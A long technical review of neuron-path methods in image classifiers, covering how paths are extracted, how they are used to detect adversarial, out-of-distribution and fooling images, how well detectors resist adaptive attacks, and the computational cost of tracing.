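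Inactive neurons cause the problem. Suppose a neuron has partial sums of 1.0 and −1.5, so the ReLU sets it to zero. If pruning removes the second input, the neuron's value becomes 1.0 and can support the predicted class, so the pruned network can then rely on a neuron that contributed nothing in the original.

To demonstrate this, Khakzar and colleagues built an algorithm to find such solutions. At each step, it estimates how much the output would change without each neuron, then removes the active neurons with the smallest estimates. It keeps inactive neurons, which may become active later. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until 10% of the neurons remained. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been inactive in the original network.

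An algorithm designed to fail can show only that failure is possible. Khakzar and colleagues also tested the actual CDRP optimisation, and its results depended on the starting values of the gates. When every gate started at 1, as in the original CDRP method, about 8% of the neurons in the top tenth had originally been inactive. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the paths matched the active neurons much less closely. The published CDRPs are therefore only mildly affected, and Khakzar and colleagues suggest that the starting value explains why those paths looked meaningful.

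This criticism doesn't apply to effective paths, because their hidden neurons were all active in the original forward pass. The trace doesn't run the reduced network, so it avoids the problem but also can't detect redundancy.

### Selecting neurons by their effect on the output

As an alternative to pruning, Khakzar and colleagues select neurons by their contribution to the output. Their simpler measure estimates how much the output would change if a neuron's value a became zero:

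c = |a × ∂output/∂a|  (12)

The derivative is the rate at which the output changes with the neuron's value. Their other measure is based on the Shapley value, the average change in the output from adding the neuron to each possible group of other neurons in its layer. A layer of 1,000 neurons has more than 10³⁰⁰ such groups, so they approximate the value by scaling the neurons up from zero in 50 steps and averaging the derivatives. With either measure, they rank all the network's neurons in a single list and take the top ones as the path.

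In a ReLU network without biases, the product inside formula 12 equals the relevance in formula 11, because for an active neuron, relevance divided by value passes from layer to layer in the same way as the derivative. The main difference is that formula 12 ignores the sign, so a neuron that counts strongly against the predicted class can be on the path.

To see what the paths encode, Khakzar and colleagues restricted the network to a path with 2% of its neurons and generated an image that maximised the output. For a photograph of figs, the contribution-based paths produced images of figs. Most of the pruned paths produced something like noise, but the CDRP with gates starting at 1 did not. For a photograph of a bird, the top neuron in the last convolutional layer of the contribution-based paths responded to birds' eyes, while the top neuron in the same layer of that CDRP responded to feathers.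 These pictures are persuasive, but they are individual examples.

They also prove that a network restricted to a contribution-based path is locally linear, meaning that within some distance of the original image, its output is an exact linear function of the pixels. Restricting the network here means fixing the neurons off the path at their values for the original image, rather than setting them to zero.

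The proof relies on a ReLU network being linear as long as no neuron switches between active and inactive. If a neuron's total before the ReLU is z, and the gradient of z with respect to the pixels has length g, then the image must move a distance of |z|/g for the neuron to reach zero. For z = 0.6 and g = 2, this distance is 0.3. Neurons off the path are constants, so they can't switch. Every neuron on the path has a positive contribution, so its value is positive and its distance to switching is more than zero. The smallest of these distances is the radius within which the restricted network is linear.

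The only fact the proof uses about the selected neurons is that they are active, so the theorem also covers effective paths, whose hidden neurons are active. It covers any random set of active neurons as well, so it can't show that a path contains the important ones. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum radius for the linear region, which could be too small to matter if a neuron's value is just above zero.

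Khakzar and colleagues use the linearity to map important pixels. They take the gradient of the restricted network's output with respect to each pixel and test the resulting maps in three ways.

- They replaced ResNet-50's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the end. A map that explains the network should change, and these did.
- They removed the least important pixels first and measured how much the output changed. On ImageNet, the area under the curve was 0.010 for both contribution measures, compared with 0.043 and 0.041 when they applied the same measures directly to pixels. Lower is better.
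- They removed the most important pixels, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the area under the curve was 0.580 for formula 12 and 0.574 for the Shapley approximation, compared with 0.723 and 0.741 for the versions applied to pixels. Lower is again better, because it means that the removed pixels were ones the network needed.

Grad-CAM, an established method that produces coarser maps, had nearly the same results in the last two tests (0.009 and 0.584), so finding the pixels that matter doesn't require tracing a path of neurons.

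These tests remove pixels from the full network, not neurons, so they support the choice of neurons only indirectly. A stricter test would compare the maps with maps made from random active neurons, to which the theorem applies equally well. Khakzar and colleagues also didn't test effective paths. Their results apply most directly to relevance-based paths, which use nearly the same scores. They may also apply to effective paths in the last hidden layer, where the trace ranks neurons by the same partial sums. Khakzar and colleagues found that their own two measures agreed most in the final layers and less in the early ones. The early layers are also where the trace can follow a pixel like Q, which supplies most of a selected neuron's value but has only a small effect on the prediction.

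## Can an unusual path reveal an adversarial image?

An adversarial image can be detected from its path if the paths of altered images differ consistently from those of normal images, even if the paths don't identify the neurons a prediction depends on. A path that does poorly in an ablation test might therefore still be useful for detection. Qiu and colleagues built their detector on this idea. It measures how well an image's path fits the class path of the class the network predicts.

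### Comparing an image's path with a class path

Jaccard similarity works for comparing two class paths, but not for comparing an image's path with a class path, because the class path is so much larger that every score is close to zero. Suppose an image's path has 1,000 synapses and the class path has 20,000. If all 1,000 are on the class path, the Jaccard similarity is 0.05. If only 800 are, it is 800/20,200, or about 0.04. An image with a path of 800 synapses, all of them on the class path, also scores 0.04, so the score doesn't distinguish a small path from a larger one that is partly off the class path.

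Qiu and colleagues therefore divide by the size of the image's path alone:

image-to-class similarity = |S ∩ S(c)| / |S|  (13)

Here S is the set of synapses on the image's path, and S(c) is the set on the path of the predicted class c. The two images whose synapses are all on the class path now score 1, and the image with 800 of its 1,000 synapses on the class path scores 0.8.

Any training image used to build the class path scores exactly 1, because the union contains its whole path, so testing whether the measure is useful requires new images. For LeNet, nearly all new images of digits scored about 1, while most adversarial images scored less.

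Even a path that fits a class poorly can score well above 0, which narrows the range of possible scores. A path of randomly chosen synapses would score about the density of the class path. If LeNet's class paths are similar in size, they share about two thirds of their synapses, so an image of one digit could easily score two thirds or more against another digit's path. The denser the class paths, the smaller the difference between the scores of good and bad fits.

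For larger networks, Qiu and colleagues calculate formula 13 separately for each layer. A single score for AlexNet would mostly reflect its convolutional layers, which contain most of its synapses. On AlexNet, adversarial images scored lower than normal ones, and the drop had almost the same pattern across layers for every attack. The drop was largest around the boundary between the convolutional and fully connected layers on AlexNet, and in the last several layers on ResNet-50.

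This pattern makes sense because an adversarial image is almost identical to a normal image of one class but is classified as another. Early layers receive nearly the same pixels as they would from the normal image, and many classes share synapses in those layers. In the last layer, the image's path and the class path lead into the same output neuron, which limits how much they can differ. The image's path therefore has to change from one class to the other in the layers in between.

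### The second-highest class

Qiu and colleagues also trace a path for each image from its second-highest logit and compare it with the path for that logit's class. They call the image's path from this logit the rank-2 path, and the usual one the rank-1 path.

Adversarial images fit their rank-2 class, the network's second choice, better than normal images do. If an attack makes the network classify a stop sign as a yield sign, "stop sign" often becomes the second choice. The image still contains a stop sign, so its rank-2 path fits the "stop sign" class path well. For an unaltered stop sign, the second choice might be "parking meter", which little in the image supports.

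The signal depends on the original class staying in second place. It should be strong when an attack makes the smallest change that fools the network, and weaker when the attack pushes the original class further down the ranking. It could also produce false alarms, because a normal photograph that contains both a cat and a dog may fit its second-highest class very well.

### The joint similarity score

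The detector combines the scores from all layers into one number, the joint similarity:

joint similarity = Σ aₗJₗ − Σ bₗJ′ₗ  (14)

Jₗ is the rank-1 similarity in layer l, and J′ₗ is the rank-2 similarity. The weights aₗ and bₗ are learned in training and can't be negative, so similarity to the predicted class can only raise the score and similarity to the second class can only lower it. The detector flags an image if its score falls below a cut-off.

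Suppose a network has two layers, with a weight of 0.5 on the earlier layer and 1 on the later one, for both ranks.

| | Rank 1, earlier layer | Rank 1, later layer | Rank 2, earlier layer | Rank 2, later layer | Joint similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.675 |
| Adversarial image | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.05 |

The normal image scores 0.475 + 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.40 = 0.675. The adversarial image scores 0.425 + 0.60 − 0.375 − 0.70 = −0.05, so a cut-off of 0.3 separates them. Most of the gap between the scores comes from the later layer, and the two ranks contribute about equally to it.

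AlexNet has eight layers with weights, so the formula uses only 16 similarities. Training penalises large weights in the formula and can set some to zero. This makes the detector easy to inspect, because each weight shows how much a layer counts. Qiu and colleagues also fed the same similarities to three more complex classifiers, including a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

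### Detection results

The main experiments used LeNet on MNIST, and AlexNet and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with θ at 0.5. Qiu and colleagues chose six attacks that alter images in different ways:

- FGSM and BIM limit the largest change to any one pixel.
- DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) keep the total size of the change small.
- JSMA changes as few pixels as possible.
- Adversarial patch covers part of the image with a visible pattern that works on many different images.

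Most of these attacks were untargeted, so any wrong class counted as a success. The researchers pooled the adversarial images from all the attacks, used 10% to fit the weights in formula 14 and tested the detector on the other 90%. For ImageNet, they altered only the first test image of each class to limit computation. The table gives results for the linear detector.

| Network | Attack or image type | AUC |
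|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Untargeted attacks | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| AlexNet | Untargeted attacks other than BIM | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| AlexNet | BIM | 0.82 |
| AlexNet | Targeted C&W | 0.94 |
| AlexNet | Patch at half the image's size | 0.90 |
| AlexNet | Random images | 0.91 |
| ResNet-50 | Untargeted attacks | 0.88 to 0.89 |

Qiu and colleagues attribute ResNet-50's higher scores to its larger number of layers, which give the detector more information. They think BIM is harder to detect because it repeatedly changes all the pixels, which makes the rank-2 path behave slightly differently. Targeted attacks are easier to detect because producing one particular class takes a larger change to the image. Larger patches were also easier to detect.

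Small differences between these figures mean little. If each attack on AlexNet produced between 500 and 900 test images, chance alone could easily shift an AUC of 0.85 by 0.01. The gap between AlexNet and ResNet-50 is about three times that size, so it is more likely to be real.

An AUC of 0.86 is clearly better than guessing, but it may not be enough for practical use. If the scores of normal and adversarial images followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC would catch about 45% of adversarial images at a cut-off that flagged 5% of normal ones. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 would catch about 75%. The test sets also contain a far larger share of adversarial images than most real systems would receive. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, the detector with an AUC of 0.86 would raise about 110 false alarms for each attack it caught at the same cut-off.

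Qiu and colleagues say the defence requires no knowledge of a specific attack. This is true of the class paths, which come only from normal training images, but less true of the weights in formula 14, which the researchers fitted to images from the same attacks they used in the test. Their separate experiment with unseen attacks, part of the comparison with CDRPs, is better evidence for the claim.

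### Comparison with CDRPs

An earlier detector was based on CDRPs, which learn a gate for each channel, and took the gate values as input. Qiu and colleagues trained the same four types of classifier on CDRPs and on path similarities, using AlexNet.

For both methods, the random forest was the most accurate classifier and the linear one the least, but the difference between them was much smaller for effective paths than for CDRPs. The linear classifier based on effective paths beat the random forest based on CDRPs except on patches and random images. Its advantage was large for the five untargeted attacks and smaller for the two targeted ones.

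On patches and random images, the linear detector based on effective paths did slightly worse than the linear one based on CDRPs. With the other three classifiers, effective paths did better on these images too. Qiu and colleagues point out that patches and random images look very different from the small changes the other attacks make. A patch or random image may change the strength of many channels at once, which would show up directly in the gate values.

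Detectors that used effective paths also needed less training data. The linear detector on AlexNet levelled off after about 100 images, while the CDRP version needed many more. This isn't surprising, since a CDRP for AlexNet has 1,152 values and the effective-path detector uses 16. On ResNet-50, the linear detector needed about 400 images. The random forest needed about 2,500 but then became much more accurate, so the paths contain information that the linear formula doesn't use.

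To test detection of unseen attacks, Qiu and colleagues added attack types to the training set one at a time and measured accuracy on all types at each step. Detectors based on effective paths worked well even on attacks they hadn't been trained on, for both AlexNet and ResNet-50. The linear CDRP detector was worse on every untargeted attack, and its accuracy on targeted attacks rose abruptly once the training set included them.

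*Ptolemy*, by Gan and colleagues, provides a second comparison. It reports an AUC of 0.94 for the original effective-path detector and 0.85 for CDRPs against C&W on ImageNet. The 0.94 is well above the 0.85 to 0.86 that the linear detector scored on untargeted attacks in the earlier paper, possibly because of a different classifier or a targeted version of the attack. *Ptolemy*'s figure for ResNet50, 0.898, is close to the earlier one. This is a useful check but not an independent one, because the two teams overlap.

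The comparison doesn't show that effective paths pick better neurons than CDRPs do. The similarities in formula 13 already include a summary of all the correctly classified training images of a class. The CDRP detector has no such summary and must learn what normal gate values look like from a fairly small set of examples. A fairer test would turn the gates into binary masks, merge them into class masks and calculate the same similarities. If CDRPs then did as well, the better detection would be due to the comparison with a class rather than the backward trace.

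### Attackers who know about the detector

In all of these experiments, the attacks were designed to fool the classifier, not the detector. A real attacker may know that the detector exists and try to fool both. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) considers attackers who don't know about the detector, those who know of it but have no access to it, and those with full access. Its attacks bypass ten earlier detection methods, so good results against unaware attackers are weak evidence that a detector is secure.

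Gan and colleagues tested *Ptolemy* against attackers with full knowledge. Their detector compares neurons instead of synapses and passes the similarity to a random forest. The attacker wants an image that the network misclassifies but whose path looks normal for the wrong class. Standard attacks adjust an image in many small steps, which requires an objective that changes smoothly with the pixels. A path doesn't change smoothly, because each neuron is either on it or not.

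The researchers therefore used activations as a smooth substitute for paths. The altered image imitates the activations of a normal image from another class. If the activations match exactly in every layer, the paths must match too.

The attack became harder to detect as it imitated more of AlexNet's eight layers, and detection accuracy was lowest when it imitated all eight. When it imitated only three, the altered images were easier to detect than those from ordinary attacks. The trend was the same for the standard backward trace and for a forward version that needs less computation. Gan and colleagues conclude that *Ptolemy* can still detect these images, although attackers do better when they know about the defence.

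Using activations as a stand-in for paths probably makes the attacker's task harder than necessary. Matching activations guarantees a matching path, but two images can have the same path and quite different activations. The attacker also doesn't need to match any particular image's path, because Formula 13 gives a full score to any path inside the class path, which is a union of many images' paths. A test based on imitating one image's activations could therefore miss much easier ways to evade the detector.

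The attack also had no limit on how much it could change an image. This is a legitimate way to test a defence, but the size of the change then has to be reported along with the detection rate. Gan and colleagues report that the attack always fooled the classifier, with a mean squared change of 0.007 on average and 0.035 at most, which they consider low. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a typical change of about 8% of the brightness range, or 19% in the worst case, which a person might well notice as grain.

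They found that detection accuracy fell only slightly as the change to the image grew. However, each point on their curve averages all the attacks with changes up to a given size, which would hide a decline among the largest changes. If accuracy were 95% for the nine tenths of images with the smallest changes and 50% for the rest, the last point on the curve would still be above 90%. They used the same kind of average to test whether attacks were harder to detect when the original and target classes had similar paths, and found no strong relationship.

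Direct attacks on the path remain mostly untested. Gan and colleagues tried a limited search for images that met the exact path condition, but the resulting images no longer looked like the originals. They leave better search methods to future work. The failure of a limited search is weak evidence of what a more capable attacker could do.

Designers' own tests have a poor record in this field. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried attacks tailored to them. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that such attacks always have to be adapted by hand to the defence. The thirteen did not include either path-based detector, so this doesn't show that *Ptolemy* fails. But *Ptolemy*'s designers also tested it themselves,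 using one main attack strategy that they built. They followed a published checklist for such evaluations and released their attack code, which makes it easier for others to try attacking it.

### An independent comparison

In *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reran effective paths and *NPC*'s relevance-based paths as baselines for their own detector, ADCP. The attackers in this comparison know nothing about the detector, but the comparison covers more kinds of unusual image.

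An ADCP path is a chain with one neuron per layer, where a "neuron" in a convolutional layer is the average of a whole channel. To find a chain for a class, ADCP starts with a random one and changes one neuron at a time, keeping each change that makes the chain better at detecting anomalies. It tries 5,000 changes per chain and builds 21 chains per class.

ADCP checks an image using the activation values along each chain. For each chain, it fits a boundary around the values that normal training images of the class produce, and it treats an image outside this boundary as anomalous. It then combines the results from the 21 chains by vote. ADCP uses how active each neuron is, whereas formula 13 uses only which synapses are on the path.

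Zhao and colleagues used five networks: a LeNet on MNIST, a VGG16 and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and another VGG16 and ResNet on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They tested effective paths both with the original kind of similarity score and by drawing 21 random chains from each class path and judging their activation values with ADCP's boundary method. They tested *NPC* only in the second way.

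The table gives average AUCs over the five networks. The attacks were FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool, C&W and PGD, which is closely related to BIM. The table also includes a much simpler method that uses no path and measures how far an image's logits are from those of normal images.

| Detector | All five attacks | All except FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Effective paths, similarity score | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Effective paths, activation values | 0.93 | 0.92 |
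| *NPC* paths, activation values | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Distance between logits | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ADCP, chains chosen with FGSM images | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| ADCP, chains chosen with all five attacks | 0.98 | 0.97 |

ADCP has a clear lead only in the last row, where it selected its chains using images from all the attacks in the test. The baselines lacked this advantage because they selected chains at random from paths built on normal images. When ADCP selected its chains using only FGSM images, it did about as well as the baselines on the other four attacks. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of knowing the attack in advance than of which paths are best.

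The choice of anomalies used to select the chains can have a large effect on detection. For C&W on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, ADCP's AUC was 0.98 with chains chosen using all the attacks and 0.85 with chains chosen using only FGSM. Zhao and colleagues argue that the choice has no significant effect. On CIFAR-10, chains chosen with images from unrelated datasets did detect most attacks nearly as well as chains chosen with adversarial images.

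The comparison with logits is more worrying for effective paths, because the original similarity score did slightly worse on average than a method that needs only the network's final outputs. If that result holds up, tracing a path would have to offer some other benefit to justify the extra computation. But the results varied widely. Against PGD, the similarity score had an AUC of 0.95 on the CIFAR-10 VGG16, where the logits had 0.80, but only 0.81 on the SVHN ResNet, where the logits had more than 0.99.

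The share of adversarial images caught varies just as widely. At a cut-off that flags 5% of normal images, the similarity score caught 62% of adversarial images on average. It caught 97% of C&W images on the SVHN VGG16, but only 8% of FGSM images on the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

These results may not be a fair test of Qiu and colleagues' detector. Zhao and colleagues computed effective paths with DeepDataProfiler, a package from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They describe the selection rule as keeping neurons whose activation exceeds a preset threshold, whereas formula 1 uses a cumulative rule. They also describe the detector as comparing an image's path with those of normal images, but don't mention the rank-2 path or the learned layer weights. Leaving out either one could have lowered the scores.

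### Images that aren't adversarial

A detector might also catch images that don't belong to any class the network knows. Qiu and colleagues tested this with random images, detecting 93.85% of them on LeNet and reaching an AUC of 0.91 on AlexNet. They suggest that effective paths let a network identify which inputs it can recognise.

Zhao and colleagues tested three kinds of image: photographs or drawings from other datasets, random noise, and "fooling images", which are meaningless patterns that a program has evolved until the network classifies them with high confidence. The table again shows average AUCs.

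| Image type | Effective paths, similarity score | Effective paths, activation values | ADCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other datasets | 0.88 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Random noise | 0.92 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Fooling images | 0.47 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

The similarity score was no better than guessing on fooling images. When it flagged 5% of normal images, it caught fewer than 9% of fooling images on every network, and fewer than 0.2% on three of the five. Zhao and colleagues explain that when a network predicts a class with high confidence, the image's path resembles that of a normal image. Effective paths can therefore reveal many images the network doesn't recognise, but not those that strongly activate the features of a class without showing an object of that class.

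Chains drawn at random from the same effective paths detected nearly all the fooling images once the detector used activation values, so the choice of neurons isn't the problem. A fooling image may activate the same neurons as a normal one, but far more strongly than usual. Formula 13 can't capture that difference because it treats every synapse on the path alike.

It isn't clear that the chains had to come from effective paths, either. For random noise on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks, Zhao and colleagues found that the best of ADCP's random starting chains often did about as well as the chains evolved from them. On adversarial images and other datasets, the evolved chains were clearly better. Comparing effective paths with random chains of neurons, using the same boundary method for both, would show how much the backward trace adds.

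In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) used paths for a related purpose outside image recognition. They found and removed backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training, in a small fully connected network that detects intrusions in network traffic.

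## What does tracing cost at inference time?

A path-based detector has to trace every image it checks, since an attacker could have altered any of them. It also needs the class paths, which the user builds once, before putting the detector into service, and reuses until the network's weights change.

### The one-off cost of class paths

Qiu and colleagues took 1.43 seconds to trace one image through all of AlexNet and 68.32 seconds for ResNet-50. Tracing 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, one at a time, would take 1.7 days for AlexNet and 79 days for ResNet-50. Tracing all of the roughly one million training images would take ten times as long. Many processors can share the work, and the code that Gan and colleagues released includes a library for this.

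Class paths take up little space. AlexNet has about half a million neurons, so a class path with one bit per neuron needs about 60 kilobytes, and the detector only has to load the path for the predicted class. The detector has to trace new images with the same θ used for the class paths, so changing θ means rebuilding the class paths. Stopping the trace early doesn't require rebuilding them, because a full class path already contains the last layers.

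### Waiting for the prediction

Tracing accounts for nearly all of the detection overhead for each new image. To decide whether to flag the image, Gan and colleagues use a random forest that takes about 2,000 operations on AlexNet, which they put at under 0.1% of the overhead.

The trace can't start until inference ends, because it starts at the predicted class, and it then has to take the layers one at a time. The time it takes is therefore added to the time for the prediction. Processing several images at once lets a system check more images per hour, but it doesn't shorten the wait for any one of them. (A trace that runs forwards can start earlier, but it has to select neurons by a different rule.)

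### Saving the partial sums

The trace also needs numbers that inference normally discards. A processor adds each partial sum to a running total immediately and saves only the final total. The trace identifies which partial sums it needs only after they have been discarded. The simplest solution is to save all of them during inference.

This takes a lot of memory even for a fairly small convolutional layer, such as one with 3 × 3 windows, 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 28 × 28 positions in each channel.

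| Values | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 64 × 28 × 28 | 50,176 |
| Weights | 64 × 576 | 36,864 |
| Outputs | 64 × 28 × 28 | 50,176 |
| Partial sums | 50,176 × 576 | 28,901,376 |

Partial sums outnumber inputs, weights and outputs combined by about 211 to 1. At two bytes each, the partial sums take up 58 MB. The accelerator that Gan and colleagues simulated has 1.5 MB of on-chip memory, so most of the partial sums would have to go to slower memory off the chip. Writing them out also delays the units that do the multiplication.

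The number is so large because a convolutional layer reuses its weights. In this example, it uses each weight in 784 products, one for each position. A fully connected layer uses each weight in one product, so it has as many partial sums as weights, and saving them only about doubles the memory.

Gan and colleagues report that saving the partial sums increases memory use by 9 to 420 times. AlexNet should be near the bottom of this range because most of its weights are in fully connected layers. It has about 714 million partial sums, roughly 12 times the number of its weights and neurons combined. The trace uses fewer than 5% of the saved partial sums, but these can't be identified until inference has finished.

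### Why sorting is slow

GPUs and AI accelerators are fast at inference because they can compute thousands of neurons at once in a pattern known beforehand, and because they can use each number they fetch from memory in many multiplications. Sorting has neither advantage, because where a number moves next depends on how it compares with the others, and each number takes part in only a quick comparison before it has to move again.

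Memory access is the main bottleneck for sorting on GPUs, according to the survey *Sorting with GPUs* (2017). *Prof-K* (2026) describes the same problem in the related task of finding the k largest values in a list. In large GPU workloads, moving the data takes longer than comparing it.

The trace only uses the largest partial sums, so it doesn't need a complete sort. But the usual selection algorithms don't suit GPUs very well either, as *Billion-scale similarity search with GPUs* (2017) explains. Quickselect repeatedly splits the list into larger and smaller values, so it still moves data unpredictably. Radix selection, which narrows down the values a few digits at a time, has to read the list several times. A heap, which keeps the largest values found so far, has to be updated one step at a time.

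*RTop-K* (2024) finds the k largest values with a binary search, raising or lowering a cut-off until k values lie above it. The method was on average 7.29 times as fast as earlier GPU methods, and up to 11.49 times as fast when the search stopped early.

A trace could use a similar search if it added up the values above the cut-off instead of counting them. For the neuron with partial sums of 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.7 and a target of 1.8, a cut-off of 1.0 gives a total of 1.5, which is too low. A cut-off of 0.6 gives 2.3, which reaches the target with the same two inputs that sorting would select. This might reduce the computation needed to trace each neuron, but tracing still could not start until inference finished.

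### How 30% more operations can take 15 times as long

Gan and colleagues found that tracing increases the number of operations on AlexNet by up to 30% at θ = 0.9. A rough count gives a similar figure. Sorting 576 partial sums takes about 5,300 comparisons, or about nine for each multiplication that produced them. If 3% of the neurons are on the path, sorting their partial sums adds about 27% to the number of operations.

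The delay is far larger than that, because a processor can do many more multiplications than sorting operations at the same time. Gan and colleagues report that tracing in software has an overhead of 15.4 times inference on AlexNet and 50.7 times on ResNet50.

Suppose a processor can do 1,000 multiplications in one step, but only 20 sorting operations. If inference needs one million multiplications and tracing needs 300,000 sorting operations, inference takes 1,000 steps and tracing takes 15,000. Tracing adds only 30% to the number of operations, but inference and tracing together take 16 times as long as inference alone.

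If the 15.4 for AlexNet is the total time and was measured at the same θ as the 30%, then each operation in the trace took on average about 48 times as long as one in inference. This average includes time spent waiting for memory and any inefficiency in the program.

The relative overhead of tracing also depends on how fast inference is. By default, the code that Gan and colleagues released uses a version of TensorFlow optimised for Intel CPUs. Moving inference to a GPU would make it much faster, but a trace left on the CPU would take as long as before, so the relative overhead would rise. Zhang and colleagues split the work this way in NNSlicer, running the forward phase on GPUs and the much slower backward phase on CPUs.

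Extraction can be slow for reasons other than sorting. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) detects adversarial images from a graph of the network's active parts, which it records during the forward pass without sorting. For ResNet-20, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, each graph has about 2,300 nodes and 109,000 connections, and takes 16 to 21 seconds to extract.

Ben Hmida and colleagues therefore consider the method best suited to offline work, such as audits and investigations. But they also report 15 to 25 milliseconds per image for the same network when it processes images in batches. Batching alone seems unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference. The longer time covers the whole process for each graph, so much of it may be spent assembling the graph rather than observing the network.

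### Extraction times in seconds

Qiu and colleagues timed the full trace, a partial trace of only the last layers, and CDRPs, the older method that learns a gate for each channel.

| Method | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CDRP | 106.4 s | 406.3 s |
| Effective path, all layers | 1.43 s | 68.32 s |
| Effective path, last layers only | 0.43 s | 0.83 s |

The full trace is 74 times as fast as CDRP on AlexNet, but only 6 times as fast on ResNet-50. The full trace is 48 times slower on ResNet-50 than on AlexNet, even though ResNet-50 does only about six times as many multiplications. This is probably because the path spreads through more layers, and every neuron on it needs its own sort. CDRP doesn't have this problem because it uses the same number of optimisation steps for any network.

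Wang and colleagues use 30 steps per image, so 106.4 seconds is about 3.5 seconds per step. That is slow for one forward and one backward pass through a network of AlexNet's size, so the comparison may partly reflect how efficiently each method was programmed.

None of these times is short enough for live video. A camera recording 30 frames per second leaves 0.033 seconds per frame, and even the partial trace on AlexNet takes 13 times as long. That trace could still be fast enough to check uploaded photographs, where a delay of half a second matters less.

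Qiu and colleagues' detector also needs a second trace for each image, starting from the second-highest logit. This trace can reuse the same forward pass but requires sorting its own neurons.

### Lowering the threshold

Lowering θ saves time by leaving fewer neurons on the path. Gan and colleagues tested three values of θ on AlexNet, using their simulated accelerator. Latency (the time until the result is ready) and energy are both relative to inference.

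| | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Latency | 4.7× | 12.3× | 25.7× |
| Energy | 2.9× | 7.7× | 15.6× |

Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 doubles the latency and makes detection worse, because the class paths overlap more. Lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the latency by more than half but reduces the AUC by 0.08. The best compromise could well lie between 0.1 and 0.5. For example, θ = 0.3 might detect nearly as well as 0.5 with much lower latency, but three settings are too few to tell.

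Latency rises more steeply at higher values of θ. Raising θ from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 7.6 times the inference time, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds another 13.4 times. The selection rule would lead us to expect this, because the trace takes the largest partial sums first, so each further share of a neuron's value requires more inputs than the last. Each of those inputs then requires its own sort in the previous layer.

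The steep rise is consistent with the tenfold difference in path size that Qiu and colleagues found between θ = 0.3 and θ = 1.0. A program that sorts a neuron's full list of inputs does the same work whether it then keeps two of them or two hundred, so lowering θ reduces the work only because fewer neurons need their inputs sorted.

### Stopping the trace early

Stopping the trace after the last few layers saves much more. Qiu and colleagues measured their detector's AUC as they included more layers, starting from the output. It stopped improving after about three layers for most attacks on AlexNet, and within ten layers on ResNet-50.

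Gan and colleagues found the same on AlexNet, where accuracy hardly improved after three layers. On their accelerator, tracing all eight layers took 11.2 times as long as tracing three and used 6.6 times as much energy. They give the overhead of the three-layer trace as 1.1 times inference for both latency and energy. This could mean that the trace adds 10% to the inference time or more than doubles it. The first seems more likely, because their introduction mentions a version of the detector with a 10% overhead.

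Limiting the trace to AlexNet's last three layers saves so much because these fully connected layers contain only 8% of the network's synapses, so a system that stores partial sums has far fewer to store. The trace also stops before it fans out through the convolutional layers. Accuracy falls only a little because the trace still reaches the boundary between the convolutional and fully connected layers, where Qiu and colleagues found the largest difference between normal and adversarial images.

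Partial tracing saves more time on deeper networks. In Qiu and colleagues' timings, it was 3.3 times as fast as full tracing on AlexNet and 82 times as fast on ResNet-50. Tracing 100 images per class to build the class paths for ResNet-50 would take 23 hours instead of 79 days.

But a shorter trace might be easier to evade. An attacker who knows that the detector checks only the last three layers has to make only those layers look normal. Gan and colleagues tested an attack that imitated a normal image in only AlexNet's last three layers. It did badly, but their detectors traced the whole network and could also pick up differences in the five layers the attack ignored. The same attack could do much better against a three-layer trace.

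A trace that stops early also leaves out the network's early layers. On AlexNet, a three-layer trace ends at the output of the last convolutional stage, so it contains no pixels and can't show which parts of the image led to the prediction. It can't be used to study how path density changes across the convolutional layers or whether classes share early features. Anyone who wants to use the path as an explanation, and not just as input to a detector, still needs the full trace.

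## How much of the cost can modified algorithms and hardware remove?

A trace that stops early covers fewer layers, but it still has to sort partial sums in each of them and cannot start until inference finishes. Gan and colleagues change the algorithm to replace sorting with an absolute threshold and to select neurons while inference is still running, which is called forward extraction. They also designed an accelerator (a chip specialised for neural networks) with extra circuits for tracing. Most of the savings come from the changes to the algorithm, but these also change the definition of a path.

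### Comparing instead of sorting

The original rule keeps the fewest inputs that together supply a share θ of a neuron's value. An absolute threshold φ judges each input on its own:

Kⱼ = all inputs k with xₖwₖⱼ > φ  (15)

The processor can make this comparison as soon as it calculates the partial sum. It then stores one bit, 1 if the partial sum is above φ and 0 if not. When the backward trace reaches neuron j, it reads these bits instead of sorting.

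This takes one comparison per partial sum, while sorting a list of 576 takes about nine per element. Storing a bit instead of a two-byte number also cuts memory by a factor of 16, from 58 MB to 3.6 MB for the convolutional layer with 28.9 million partial sums.

The absolute rule doesn't guarantee that the selected inputs supply any particular share of a neuron's value. A neuron with 500 partial sums of 0.002 has a value of 1, but at φ = 0.5 the trace selects none of its inputs and that branch of the path ends. But the rule does treat inputs with equal partial sums the same way. If a neuron has 100 partial sums of 1 and 98 of −1, the cumulative rule at θ = 0.5 keeps only one of the 100, while the absolute rule at φ = 0.5 keeps them all.

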